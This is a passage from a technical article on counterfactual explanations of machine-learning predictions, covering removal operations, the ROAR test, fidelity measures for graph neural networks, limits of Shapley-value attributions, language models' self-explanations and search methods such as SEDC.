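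Hase and colleagues reject the usual form of the objection. They point out that, for a single trained model, there is no doubt that confidence fell because someone replaced the inputs and this model responds to the replacement that way. Asking what it would have done if such inputs had been familiar is asking about a different model.

Their own objection starts from people's expectation that an explanation reflects what the model learned from data. Suppose we train a language model to label single words as positive or negative, and explain its predictions by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation then compares the original prediction with the model's output for the mask token, which did not appear in that training. That output depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings, so the explanations do too. Replacing the word does change the predicted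 class, but that change doesn't show what the model learned about the word.

### What each remedy costs

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", to evaluate methods that rank pixels by importance. The test removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks from scratch on the modified images, and measures how far accuracy falls. They applied it to 18 ranking methods at several levels of removal, with five new networks each time. The basic methods, such as ranking pixels by the gradient of the output, did no better than random rankings. Only some of the methods that combine many noisy estimates did better.

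They also checked the test on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the class. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed inputs in this order, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless inputs.

However, retraining tests a different model from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the inputs may have been useless, or other inputs may carry the same information. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the criticism more directly, arguing that results from a series of retrained models reflect which features matter in the dataset more than which features matter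 to one particular model. This is a serious limitation for counterfactual explanations, which are meant to explain why one model made one prediction.

A better ROAR score also doesn't guarantee a better explanation. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred maps of pixel importance. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but in the 2026 version of the paper it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. With ROAD, a later variant meant to fix some of ROAR's problems, it improved the average score in 78 of 81.

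The shape of the removed area seems to be part of the reason. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels and 28% when they removed one random rectangle. Neither choice depends on the network, so a method that prefers compact regions has an advantage in ROAR whether or not those regions matter to the network it is supposed to explain.

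Another remedy is to train the model on inputs with parts missing. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training text, with the same label but with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens left. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets and made the models much less sensitive to removal itself. The choice among the five removal operations also mattered, but much less than the training did. Jain and colleagues got a similar result with images. After they trained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out, removing parts of an image in the order of the model's own LIME ranking affected its predictions more than removing them in random order.

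Unlike ROAR, this lets the developer explain the model that people will use. But the developer must choose it before training, so it doesn't help with a model already in service. It also changes what removal means. According to Covert and colleagues, a classifier trained with missing inputs and the usual loss function learns to predict the class from whatever remains. This makes it close to the averaging formula above, with the same weakness as in the temperature example, so the prediction may not change if other inputs reveal the missing one.

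Generated infill leaves the model unchanged and is meant to keep the altered input realistic. The best-known version is FIDO-CA (Chang and colleagues, 2018). As Covert and colleagues describe it, a second network uses the rest of the image to generate content for the gap. The method then searches for pixels that keep the score high, with a penalty for each pixel kept, so it produces factual explanations. One could use the same infill for the removal test.

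The result then depends on the second network. If we remove a dog's head, a generator given the dog's body will probably draw another dog's head. The classifier still predicts "dog", so the head fails the removal test even if the classifier relied on it. A generator can also draw evidence for another class, in which case the head passes the test because of what was drawn in its place. *GANMEX* used a generator to supply baselines and got better ROAR scores than with baselines of zeros. Given what Song and colleagues found, that is only weak evidence that the explanations describe the classifier better.

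### Removing part of a graph

In a graph, one can delete edges or blank out nodes, and this choice has changed a published comparison. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) presents SubgraphX, which searches for a connected piece of the graph that contributes strongly to the prediction. The paper reports fidelity, which is how much the model's confidence in its original class falls when the explanation is removed. On 50 molecules, SubgraphX's explanations had a fidelity of 0.55, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer.

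Yuan and colleagues had removed the explanation by setting its nodes' features to zero. Bajaj and colleagues objected that this left the edges in place, so the nodes could still receive messages and pass them on. When they blocked messages along the explanation's edges instead, SubgraphX's fidelity fell sharply. They didn't test the dataset that produced the 0.55, so there is no corrected figure for it.

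Blocking the messages lowered fidelity, even though it sounds like the more thorough removal. To see how this can happen, suppose a node averages the features of four neighbours, which all equal 1, and the class requires an average of at least 0.5. If we set three of the neighbours to zero, they still count in the average, so it drops to 0.25 and the class changes. If we delete the edges to those three neighbours instead, the average includes only the remaining neighbour, so it stays at 1 and the class doesn't change.

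Deleting edges is incomplete in a different way. The fidelity formula that Bajaj and colleagues give removes only the edges, so a nitrogen atom that loses its bonds is still in the molecule, and its features still enter the pool from which the GNN computes the class. So neither experiment removed the whole chemical group, and we can't tell from the fall in fidelity which of the two scores is closer to the truth.

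Yuan and colleagues kept the edges because graphs are very sensitive to changes in structure. SubgraphX also zeroes features during its search, so Bajaj and colleagues scored it on a different kind of removal from the one it used to search. They trained their own explainer by lowering edge weights, which is much closer to the removal they used for scoring. A fair comparison would score every method under both operations.

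The usual definitions allow this kind of disagreement. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines the score for removing important "nodes/edges/node features" without specifying which. The names also vary. The survey calls the removal score Fidelity+, while *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses Fidelity-Minus for the effect of removal and Fidelity-Plus for how well the important subgraph preserves the prediction. Anyone comparing published scores has to check what the researchers removed and how.

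In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce the damage by removing only part of the explanation at a time. They delete each of its edges with a probability of 0.1, repeat this many times, and average the fall in confidence. Most of the resulting graphs are close to the original, so the GNN is more likely to handle them properly.

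To test the new score, Zheng and colleagues used datasets in which a known pattern, such as a ring of nodes, determines the class. They made worse and worse explanations by deleting edges from the pattern and adding others, then checked whether fidelity ranked them correctly. A perfect score would have a correlation of −1 with the number of wrong edges. With ordinary removal, the correlation was above zero in four of the eight combinations of network and dataset, so worse explanations tended to score higher. With the new score, it was −0.99 or −1 in seven of the eight. In the eighth, both scores ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order. They suggest that this GNN, which was designed to classify whole graphs, generalised poorly when classifying nodes.

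However, the trials behind their score seldom remove all the edges at once. If an explanation has two edges and the prediction needs both, the prediction changes whenever at least one disappears, which happens in 19% of the trials. If either edge alone is enough, the prediction changes only when both disappear, which happens in 1% of the trials. Removing the whole explanation changes the class in both cases, yet the second explanation's score is only one nineteenth as high. The new score is useful for ranking explanations, but it can't replace the removal test when the evidence is redundant.

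### Which option suits which data

For **tabular data about people**, replacing an input with its mean or a typical value is usually the best start, because the result is easy to explain. For example, the lender would have refused the loan if the applicant's payment record had been average. Zero works when it means absence, as with the number of previous loans. If the inputs are strongly related, averaging the model's predictions over values from the whole dataset shows which inputs the model uses, while averaging only over values that fit the other inputs avoids impossible records.

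For **text**, deleting words works well if the model only counts words, because the shortened document is still an ordinary one. If the model uses word order, deletion can leave broken sentences. Replacing words with a mask token avoids this, but the effect on the prediction is meaningful only if the model's training on the task included mask tokens. Developers who control the training can include them, with a small loss of accuracy.

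For **images**, the best option depends on the network. With a vision transformer, one can leave out tokens, so no fill is needed. With a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, training with missing patches is the best-supported remedy. If retraining isn't possible, one can repeat the test with several fills, such as black, the mean colour and generated infill, and trust a set more if removing it changes the class with every fill. Blurring is suitable only for testing the effect of fine detail.

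For **graphs**, deleting edges suits explanations made of edges, because it tests whether those connections mattered. If the explanation is a group of atoms or other nodes, deleting the nodes together with their edges comes closer to removing the group. This changes the structure most, so the GNN's prediction may change because the graph is damaged rather than because that group mattered. A useful check is whether removing other connected groups of the same size changes the class just as often.

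## Testing whether an existing explanation changes the prediction

Once we have chosen a removal operation, we can test an explanation with a few runs of the model, whichever method produced it:

1. Fix the removal operation before seeing any results, and use it for every explanation in the comparison.
2. Run the model on the original input, and record the class and the confidence.
3. Remove the whole explanation at once, run the model again, and record both. If the class has changed, the explanation is counterfactual.
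4. When comparing methods, make each one select the same number of inputs, because removing more inputs usually changes more predictions.
5. Remove random sets of the same size, and record how often the class changes.

The random sets show how much of the effect depends on which inputs are removed. Suppose that removing ten-edge explanations changes the predicted class of 70 molecules out of 100. If removing ten random edges changes the class of 65, the choice of edges makes little difference. If it changes the class of only 5, the explanations contain edges that matter to the prediction. The random sets should also have a similar shape to the explanations, since removing a connected group of edges may affect the prediction more or less than removing scattered ones.

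A set that passes this test may still be reducible. To check, we remove each smaller selection of its inputs separately and see whether the prediction still changes. This takes 2ᵏ − 2 more runs for a set of k inputs, or 62 for six words and 32,766 for fifteen edges. If we know that removing more inputs never restores the original class, k runs are enough. We put back each input in turn while leaving the others out, and the set is irreducible if the original class returns every time.

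### Measures based on confidence and on class

Let p(z) be the model's confidence in the original class c when its input is z. Researchers mostly use four measures:

| Measure | Definition | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, or comprehensiveness | p(x) − p(remove(S)) | high |
| Sufficiency | p(x) − p(keep(S)) | low |
| Probability of necessity | share of inputs for which C(remove(S)) ≠ c | high |
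| Probability of sufficiency | share of inputs for which C(keep(S)) = c | high |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the usual measures for text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) defined them in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. For methods that give each word a score, they remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results, so that the outcome doesn't depend on one choice of percentage. They also score a random ordering of the words. The table gives the average comprehensiveness on four of the datasets for LIME, attention (the weights with which the network combines words) and random orderings.

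| Dataset | LIME | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.187 | 0.129 | 0.058 |
| FEVER (checking claims against sources) | 0.212 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.437 | 0.105 | 0.081 |
| Evidence Inference (results of medical trials) | 0.006 | −0.002 | −0.001 |

Attention's score of 0.037 on FEVER is only slightly better than that of the random ordering in the last column. On Evidence Inference, attention agreed well with the passages that people had marked, scoring 0.506 out of 1 for agreement, compared with 0.014 for a random ordering. Yet removing the words it ranked highest had no effect on the model's confidence, so an explanation can look right to a reader and still fail the removal test. That model was also poor at its task, and DeYoung and colleagues note that such models tend to show little difference between rankings.

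For graphs, *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) instead uses two percentages based on the predicted class. The "probability of necessity" (PN) is the percentage of test cases in which removing the explanation changes the class, and the "probability of sufficiency" (PS) is the percentage in which the explanation alone preserves it. The names are borrowed from the theory of causation. The paper combines the two into a single score, 2 × PN × PS / (PN + PS), which is low if either percentage is low. This score still needs a limit on explanation size, because the whole graph is always sufficient, and it is also counterfactual whenever the model gives an empty graph a different class.

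### Why a large fall in confidence may not change the class

Fidelity measures how much the confidence changes, not whether it crosses the decision threshold. In the spam filter described at the start, deleting a word lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.60, a fidelity of 0.39, without changing the class. A fall from 0.52 to 0.48 would change the class with a fidelity of only 0.04.

With more than two classes, whether the prediction changes also depends on how the other classes share the lost confidence. Suppose a model's confidence in "dog" falls from 0.90 to 0.40. If "cat" rises to 0.35 and "fox" to 0.25, the prediction is still "dog". If "cat" rises to 0.55 and "fox" stays at 0.05, the prediction becomes "cat", although the fidelity is 0.50 in both cases. With K classes, the prediction always stays the same if its confidence remains above 0.5 and always changes if its confidence drops below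 1/K. For an image classifier with 1,000 classes, the prediction could therefore either change or stay the same when its confidence falls to between 0.001 and 0.5.

Average fidelity can rank one method above another that changes more predictions. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions between two classes, each with a confidence of 0.95. Removing method A's explanations lowers every confidence to 0.60, while removing method B's lowers 50 of them to 0.45 and leaves the other 50 unchanged. Method A has the higher average fidelity, 0.35 compared with 0.25, but removing its explanations changes no predictions, while removing method B's changes 50.

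A published average fidelity is therefore weak evidence of how many predictions changed. Yuan and colleagues reported an average of 0.55 for SubgraphX. With two classes, the probability of the predicted class can fall by at most 0.5 without changing the prediction, so an average of 0.55 guarantees only that at least a tenth of the predictions changed.

Confidence is still worth recording because, when the class stays the same, the change in confidence shows whether removal nearly changed the prediction or had no effect.

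### One set of weights, three decision rules

Importance weights have a similar problem, and a three-input example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues shows why. The decision is "yes" when A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ is at least 1. The table shows how much each input adds to the score when we restore all three from zero in each of the six possible orders. Each input's average is its Shapley value.

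| Order of restoring | Added by A₁ | Added by A₂ | Added by A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A₁, A₃, A₂ | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| A₂, A₁, A₃ | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A₂, A₃, A₁ | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| A₃, A₁, A₂ | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| A₃, A₂, A₁ | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 10 |

A₃ never affects the decision. Its high value comes from the first four rows, where it adds 10 or 20 points to a score that has already reached 1. In the last two rows, it comes first and adds nothing.

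Calculating the Shapley values for the decision, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, correctly gives A₃ a value of zero. But the values are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0 whether the rule needs both A₁ and A₂ or only one of them. If one is enough, the first of the two to be restored changes the decision to "yes" and gets the full value of 1; if both are needed, the second does. Each input is restored before the other in half of the orders, so each averages 0.5 under either rule.

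Fernández-Loría and colleagues also give a third rule with the same values:

| Score (the decision is "yes" at 1 or more) | Shapley values for the decision | Irreducible counterfactual sets |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A₁, A₂} |
| A₁A₂ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A₁}, {A₂} |
| A₁ + A₂ − 2A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3A₁A₂A₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A₁}, {A₂}, {A₃} |

Under the third rule, A₃ has a value of zero, yet removing it alone turns "yes" into "no". Restoring A₃ turns a "no" into a "yes" if both other inputs are present, and a "yes" into a "no" if only one is. Each change happens in two of the six orders, so they cancel out.

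The same thing happened with real loan data. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a model on loans from Lending Club, a company that arranges loans between individuals, and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 23%. For one refused applicant, they considered only the loan amount and the income. Replacing either with its average would have got the loan approved, and SHAP, a widely used tool for estimating Shapley values, gave each a weight of 0.5. They then lowered the limit by 2.5 percentage points. Approval now required replacing both, but each weight was still 0.5.

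SHAP ranked the same features as most important for two refused loans, but one loan had six irreducible counterfactual sets and the other had fifteen. The only set the two loans shared was the loan amount by itself.

### What importance weights can't tell us

These examples use three inputs and one kind of weight. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result about a slightly different question, namely how a model's output responds when one input changes a little. For example, someone might want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower a loan applicant's score.

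The theorem covers every method whose weights are *complete* and *linear*. Weights are complete if they add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the baseline. They are linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's weight depends only on its own function. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

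The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question. A baseline of zero usually does.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in either of the two ways we want to tell apart near the current value, and to follow a simple bent line elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks are flexible enough for most such questions.

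The theorem applies to any rule that uses only a model's weights to decide between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". If a is the rule's lowest chance of being right on any model that rises, and b is the same for models that fall, then a + b is at most 1. Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each.

Two models with a single input can give that input the same weight but respond in opposite ways when it changes. Suppose the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. The first model outputs the input itself. The second model's output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls, passing through 1 when the input is 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the input a weight of 1 in both. But raising the input to 1.1 raises the first model's output to 1.1 and lowers the second's to 0.9. The weight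 depends on the output at the distant baseline, and a flexible model can match the outputs at both endpoints while varying freely between them. The proof constructs such pairs for any two behaviours.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which these methods give the right answer. The plain gradient also gives the right answer if the change is small enough. Because a and b describe the worst case, the theorem leaves open whether the weights usually work for networks that people actually train.

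Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether each explanation method's weights could show which direction raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

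People do read weights this way in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2021), who took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria for cancer trials had no effect on a trial's measured outcome. Under the third rule in the table above, someone reasoning this way would dismiss an input that changes the decision by itself.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the removal test, since removal usually takes an input all the way to its baseline value. With a single baseline, completeness guarantees that the weights add up to the exact fall in the score when we remove every input. But the three decision rules show that the weights don't determine what happens when we remove only some of them.

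Retraining is another reason for caution. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Two equally accurate models may each rely on a different one of two correlated inputs. A ranking must then change between the models, misrepresent one of them, or leave the two inputs unranked. This isn't a problem if we only want to explain one fixed model.

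The alternative is to run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that they can answer their question reliably with enough runs, provided there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. One of their examples tests whether a model reacts to small changes in the ten pixels of a watermark. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect a reaction more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The removal test needs only one run per set because the removal values are fixed in advance.

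### What audits of graph explanations found

Kosan and colleagues ran the removal test on seven methods that produce factual explanations of GNNs, including GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX. They removed one to ten edges from the graphs in six datasets, and the predicted class seldom changed. It changed least often in the datasets of proteins and film actors, whose graphs have many edges, and more often in those with smaller graphs. They point out that these methods were not designed to pass this test.

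Tan and colleagues got much higher pass rates. They tested GNNExplainer, CF-GNNExplainer, Gem and their own method, CF². CF-GNNExplainer looks for edges whose removal changes the class, Gem trains a second network to produce explanations, and CF² looks for edges that are both sufficient and counterfactual. The table shows two of their molecule datasets. Mutag₀ contains molecules labelled as mutagenic or not, and NCI1 contains compounds tested against lung cancer cells.

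| Method | Mutag₀: class changes when removed | Mutag₀: class stays when kept | Mutag₀: edges | NCI1: class changes when removed | NCI1: class stays when kept | NCI1: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 72% | 97% | 15 | 92% | 62% | 15 |
| Gem | 83% | 76% | 15 | 99% | 52% | 15 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 96% | 7% | 7.7 | 97% | 31% | 7.8 |
| CF² | 97% | 100% | 15.0 | 100% | 64% | 17.7 |

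GNNExplainer's explanations pass 72% and 92% of the time here, although they are factual. Their size probably explains much of the difference from Kosan and colleagues' results. These molecules have about 32 edges on average, so deleting 15 removes nearly half of them. Tan and colleagues didn't report how often deleting 15 random edges would have changed the class, so we can't tell how much of GNNExplainer's pass rate is due to its choice of edges. CF-GNNExplainer's result is more impressive because it changed the class more often by deleting about half as many edges.

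The selection of molecules may also have helped on Mutag₀. Tan and colleagues kept only mutagenic molecules that contain a benzene ring with a nitro group attached, and non-mutagenic molecules that don't. This removed every molecule that must be mutagenic for some other reason, so the GNN had less need to learn other evidence.

The removal test sometimes can't distinguish between methods. On Tree-Cycles, an artificial dataset in which the GNN has to recognise nodes that belong to a ring, all four methods passed the test 100% of the time, even though their explanations matched the actual rings to very different degrees. Each ring has six edges, and removing any one of them breaks it, so a method can pass after finding just one.

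Tan and colleagues checked their measures on three datasets where they knew which pattern determined the class. On all three, their combined score ranked the four methods in the same order as their agreement with the known pattern. The removal test alone did not always match that order. On Mutag₀, CF-GNNExplainer came second on removal but last on agreement, because it tends to find only part of the pattern, and removing that part is enough to break the pattern. Four methods provide limited evidence, but the result supports reporting both tests.

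Methods designed to produce counterfactual explanations often fail too. Kosan and colleagues tested three of them on whole graphs: RCExplainer, which Bajaj and colleagues trained; CF², adjusted to search only for counterfactual sets; and CLEAR, which generates an altered graph and can add edges as well as remove them. The table shows how often they *failed* to change the class.

| Dataset | RCExplainer | CF² | CLEAR |
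|---|---|---|---|
| Mutag | 40% | 90% | 55% |
| Mutagenicity | 40% | 50% | out of memory |
| AIDS | 91% | 98% | 84% |
| Proteins | 96% | 100% | out of memory |
| IMDB-B (film actors) | 72% | 81% | 96% |
| ogbg-molhiv | 90% | 96% | out of memory |

When RCExplainer succeeded, it usually removed a single edge. CLEAR failed least often on AIDS, a dataset of small molecules tested against HIV, but it made about 165 changes per graph. These molecules have only about 16 edges, so most of the changes must have been additions, and the result hardly explains the prediction for the original molecule.

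Kosan and colleagues take the high failure rates as a sign that the methods need improvement, which may be right, but some of these graphs may have no counterfactual set of edges. If a GNN gives a molecule its default class, deleting bonds may never change the prediction. The failure rate also depends heavily on the network. On the AIDS dataset, RCExplainer failed on 91% of graphs with one GNN design and 10% with another. To find out whether the method or the network was responsible, one would have to search some small graphs exhaustively and count how many have a counterfactual set.

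### Explanations that language models give of themselves

We can also ask a language model to explain its own prediction. Suppose it predicts that a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have to be different for it to predict low risk, and the model answers that his blood pressure would have to be 110. We can test this by describing the same patient with a blood pressure of 110 and asking for a prediction. We do this in a new conversation so that the model's earlier answers can't influence the new prediction.

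This kind of explanation gives a nearby input that is classified differently, so it requires no removal values. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models this way, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on three simple tasks: predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 based on age and education, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could ask a model about every one and map exactly where its answer changed.

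They then asked the model for a counterfactual for each input and checked whether it was valid and minimal. A counterfactual is *valid* if the model changes its prediction when given it in a new conversation, and *minimal* if no smaller change would have worked. To measure how far a counterfactual overshoots, they took its distance from the original input and subtracted the distance to the nearest input that changes the prediction.

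When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave valid answers, but these were far from minimal. All of o3's answers were valid, but on average they overshot by 16% of the full range of possible inputs for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house allowed, with 10,000 square feet and five bedrooms, in 46% of cases. Across all models and tasks, only about 3% of answers were the smallest change that would work.

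High validity is therefore weak evidence that a model's self-explanations reflect how it makes decisions. Someone who knew nothing about the model could answer "the largest house possible" and nearly always be right. This strategy provides a baseline for self-explanations, just as random sets do for the removal test.

When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of valid answers fell from 97% to 36%. Only about 40% of o3's answers were valid, though these now overshot by only 1% or 2%. About 15% of all answers were exactly the smallest change, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. A doctor who relied on such an answer would often be wrong about what the model would predict.

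Several checks support this result. The pattern held for Llama 3.3 70B with three other distance measures and with 20 wordings of each request. The model's predictions were also consistent enough for the test to be meaningful. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task in 50 ways, 91% of the invalid answers stayed invalid under every wording.

More capable models did no better overall, and neither did those that reason at length before answering. But all seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer results suggest that size helps. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models' edits change the models' own decisions more often and increasingly target evidence that people also consider important.

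Validity and minimality still conflict. In the same study, some prompts guided the model with a rationale, meaning the evidence for the decision. These edits were smaller and closer to human judgement, but they changed the model's decision less often. Readers would probably find these explanations more convincing, although they describe the model less accurately.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a different test, in which people or other language models predict a model's answers to altered questions, with and without its self-explanation. The score is the gain in accuracy from seeing the explanation. This test can detect an explanation that is true but useless. For example, the advice about the largest house would pass a validity test, but it wouldn't help anyone predict the model's answer for a house of ordinary size.

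## Searching for a set of inputs whose removal changes the prediction

If removing the inputs in an explanation doesn't change the prediction, we can search for a set whose removal does. Search methods only run the model on altered inputs, so they work with any classifier that returns a score.

### Trying every set

The simplest method tries removing each input on its own, then each pair, then each set of three, and so on until the predicted class changes. The first set it finds is as small as possible. It is also irreducible, because the method has already tried removing each of its proper subsets and none changed the class.

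The number of sets soon becomes unmanageable. For a document with 100 different words:

| Words removed | Number of sets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 161,700 |
| 5 | 75,287,520 |
| 10 | about 17 trillion |
| any number | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At a thousand model runs per second, testing every set of up to five words in a 100-word text takes about 22 hours, and testing every set of up to ten takes more than 600 years. Martens and Provost suggest full enumeration only for very short texts, such as search queries and tweets. For neural networks, no known method avoids this growth in the worst case, so most searches are not guaranteed to find a smallest set.

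### Best-first search

Martens and Provost's own method is SEDC, short for "Search for Explanations for Document Classification". It works as follows:

1. Remove each input by itself and run the model. If the class changes, save that input as an explanation. Otherwise, put it on a list of candidates with its score.
2. Take the candidate that leaves the lowest score for the original class.
3. Make larger sets by adding each of the other inputs to it in turn, skipping any set that contains an explanation already found.
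4. Run the model with each larger set removed. Save the sets that change the class, and put the others on the list.
5. Repeat from step 2 until there are enough explanations or the search reaches a fixed number of rounds.
6. Prune each explanation by testing whether some of its inputs can be put back without restoring the original class.

Earlier candidates stay on the list, so the search can return to one of them if the current set stops making progress. If it never has to return to an earlier candidate, finding a set of ten words in a 100-word document takes 100 + 99 + ... + 91 = 955 runs.

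### Why this finds a smallest set in a linear model

Let wᵢ be the amount by which removing input i lowers the score. In a linear model, this amount is the same whichever other inputs are missing, so

f(remove(S)) = f(x) − (the sum of wᵢ over all i in S).

Suppose there are two classes and the original one requires a score of at least t. The class changes when the wᵢ of the removed inputs sum to more than f(x) − t. Among all sets of k inputs, the k inputs with the largest wᵢ have the largest sum, so if any set of k inputs changes the class, these k do too. SEDC adds inputs in this order, so the first explanation it finds is as small as possible. It is also irreducible, since a proper subset that changed the class would be a smaller explanation.

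With more than two classes, the prediction changes as soon as any other class scores higher than the original one. The removals that most narrow the gap between the original class and one competing class may barely narrow it for another, so SEDC can miss the smallest set even if every score is linear. We can restore the guarantee by ordering the inputs separately for each competing class, by how much removing each input narrows that gap, and keeping the smallest set found.

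For a non-linear model, the equation above does not hold, so the proof fails. The effect of removing an input depends on which other inputs have been removed, so the k inputs with the largest separate effects may not have the largest joint effect.

### A search by hand

The earlier three-input rule, A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ with a threshold of 1, shows what can go wrong.

| Round | Remaining score after each removal | Next step |
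|---|---|---|
| 1 | {A₁}: 11, {A₂}: 11, {A₃}: 2 | expand {A₃} |
| 2 | {A₁, A₃}: 1, {A₂, A₃}: 1 | expand {A₁, A₃} (a tie) |
| 3 | {A₁, A₂, A₃}: 0 | the class has changed |

The search starts with A₃, as a ranking by Shapley values does. A₃ has the largest effect on the score but none on the decision. Removing A₁ as well leaves a score of 1, which still just reaches the threshold. The class changes only when the search also removes A₂.

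By this point the search has tested six of the seven possible sets, all except {A₁, A₂}, which is the only irreducible counterfactual set. Pruning then tries putting inputs back. When we put A₃ back, the score stays at 0, so A₃ didn't need to be removed. When we also put back either A₁ or A₂, the decision returns to "yes", so pruning stops at {A₁, A₂}.

### Why putting back one input at a time may not be enough

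Putting back each input by itself is the quick way to check irreducibility, and it is reliable for a linear model with two classes. If an input in the set lowers the original class's score, putting it back leaves the class changed, so the set is reducible. If every input in the set supports the original class, putting back more of them can only raise its score. Therefore, if each input restores the class by itself, any larger group does too.

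In a non-linear model, a set can pass this check and still be reducible. Suppose a model outputs whether the number of active inputs is odd or even, and three are active. Removing all three changes the prediction from "odd" to "even", and putting any one back restores "odd", so the set looks irreducible. But removing just one input leaves two active, which also gives "even", so each input is a counterfactual set by itself. The check misses this because removing a second input undoes the change.

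Fernández-Loría and colleagues test every subset of the set they find. The number of subsets doubles with each added input, so for large sets a reasonable compromise is to put inputs back one at a time and in pairs, and to report that only these combinations were checked.

### How well the search works on web pages

Martens and Provost tested SEDC on 25,706 web pages, half of which contained adult content. They trained two support vector machines, a type of classifier then common for text. The linear one classified 96.2% of the test pages correctly and the non-linear one 93.3%. They limited each explanation to 30 words.

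| | Linear model | Non-linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Pages explained | 84% | 82% |
| Average size of the smallest explanation found | 15.1 words | 11.1 words |
| Average time to the first explanation | 3 seconds | 169 seconds |

The non-linear model took longer because each run was slower. The search didn't have to turn back more often.

Some pages contained so much evidence that they had no explanation within the limit, including one that needed about 40 removals. Pages that the linear model had wrongly classified as adult were easier to explain. The search succeeded on 90% of them, with an average explanation of 9.2 words, compared with 76% and 15.3 words for pages that really were adult. We would expect this difference, since a real adult site usually has more surplus evidence than a page that resembles one by accident.

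Martens and Provost checked for smaller explanations by trying to replace two words of an explanation with one other word from the page, then three with two, and so on up to five. This shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations, by one word each, and took up to two hours for a single explanation. They also never found an explanation that needed pruning.

These results are encouraging, but the extra search was narrow. Martens and Provost skipped any type of replacement with more than 5,000 combinations, and replacing three words on a 100-word page already exceeds that limit. On pages at least that long, they can't have tested much beyond replacing two words with one. Their models also used only word counts, so words interacted less than they do in a network that processes whole sentences.

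SEDC also explained all 46 adult pages that the model had misclassified as "not adult", although that was the default class. For each page, it found words whose removal made the model classify the page as adult. In one case, these were "watch" and "bikini". Martens and Provost suggest that the training data may have had too few adult pages that mentioned bikinis.

### Letting LIME or SHAP choose the order

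Ramon and colleagues compared SEDC with LIME-C and SHAP-C. These two methods first rank all the inputs by their LIME or SHAP scores, calculated using about 5,000 altered copies of the original, then remove them in that order until the class changes. The comparison covered 13 datasets, three of text and ten of behaviour, such as which films people had watched. The non-linear models for the behavioural data were neural networks. The table shows the average percentage of predictions for which each method found an explanation of at most 30 inputs.

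| | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | 99.3% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Non-linear models | 88.7% | 92.7% | 90.6% |

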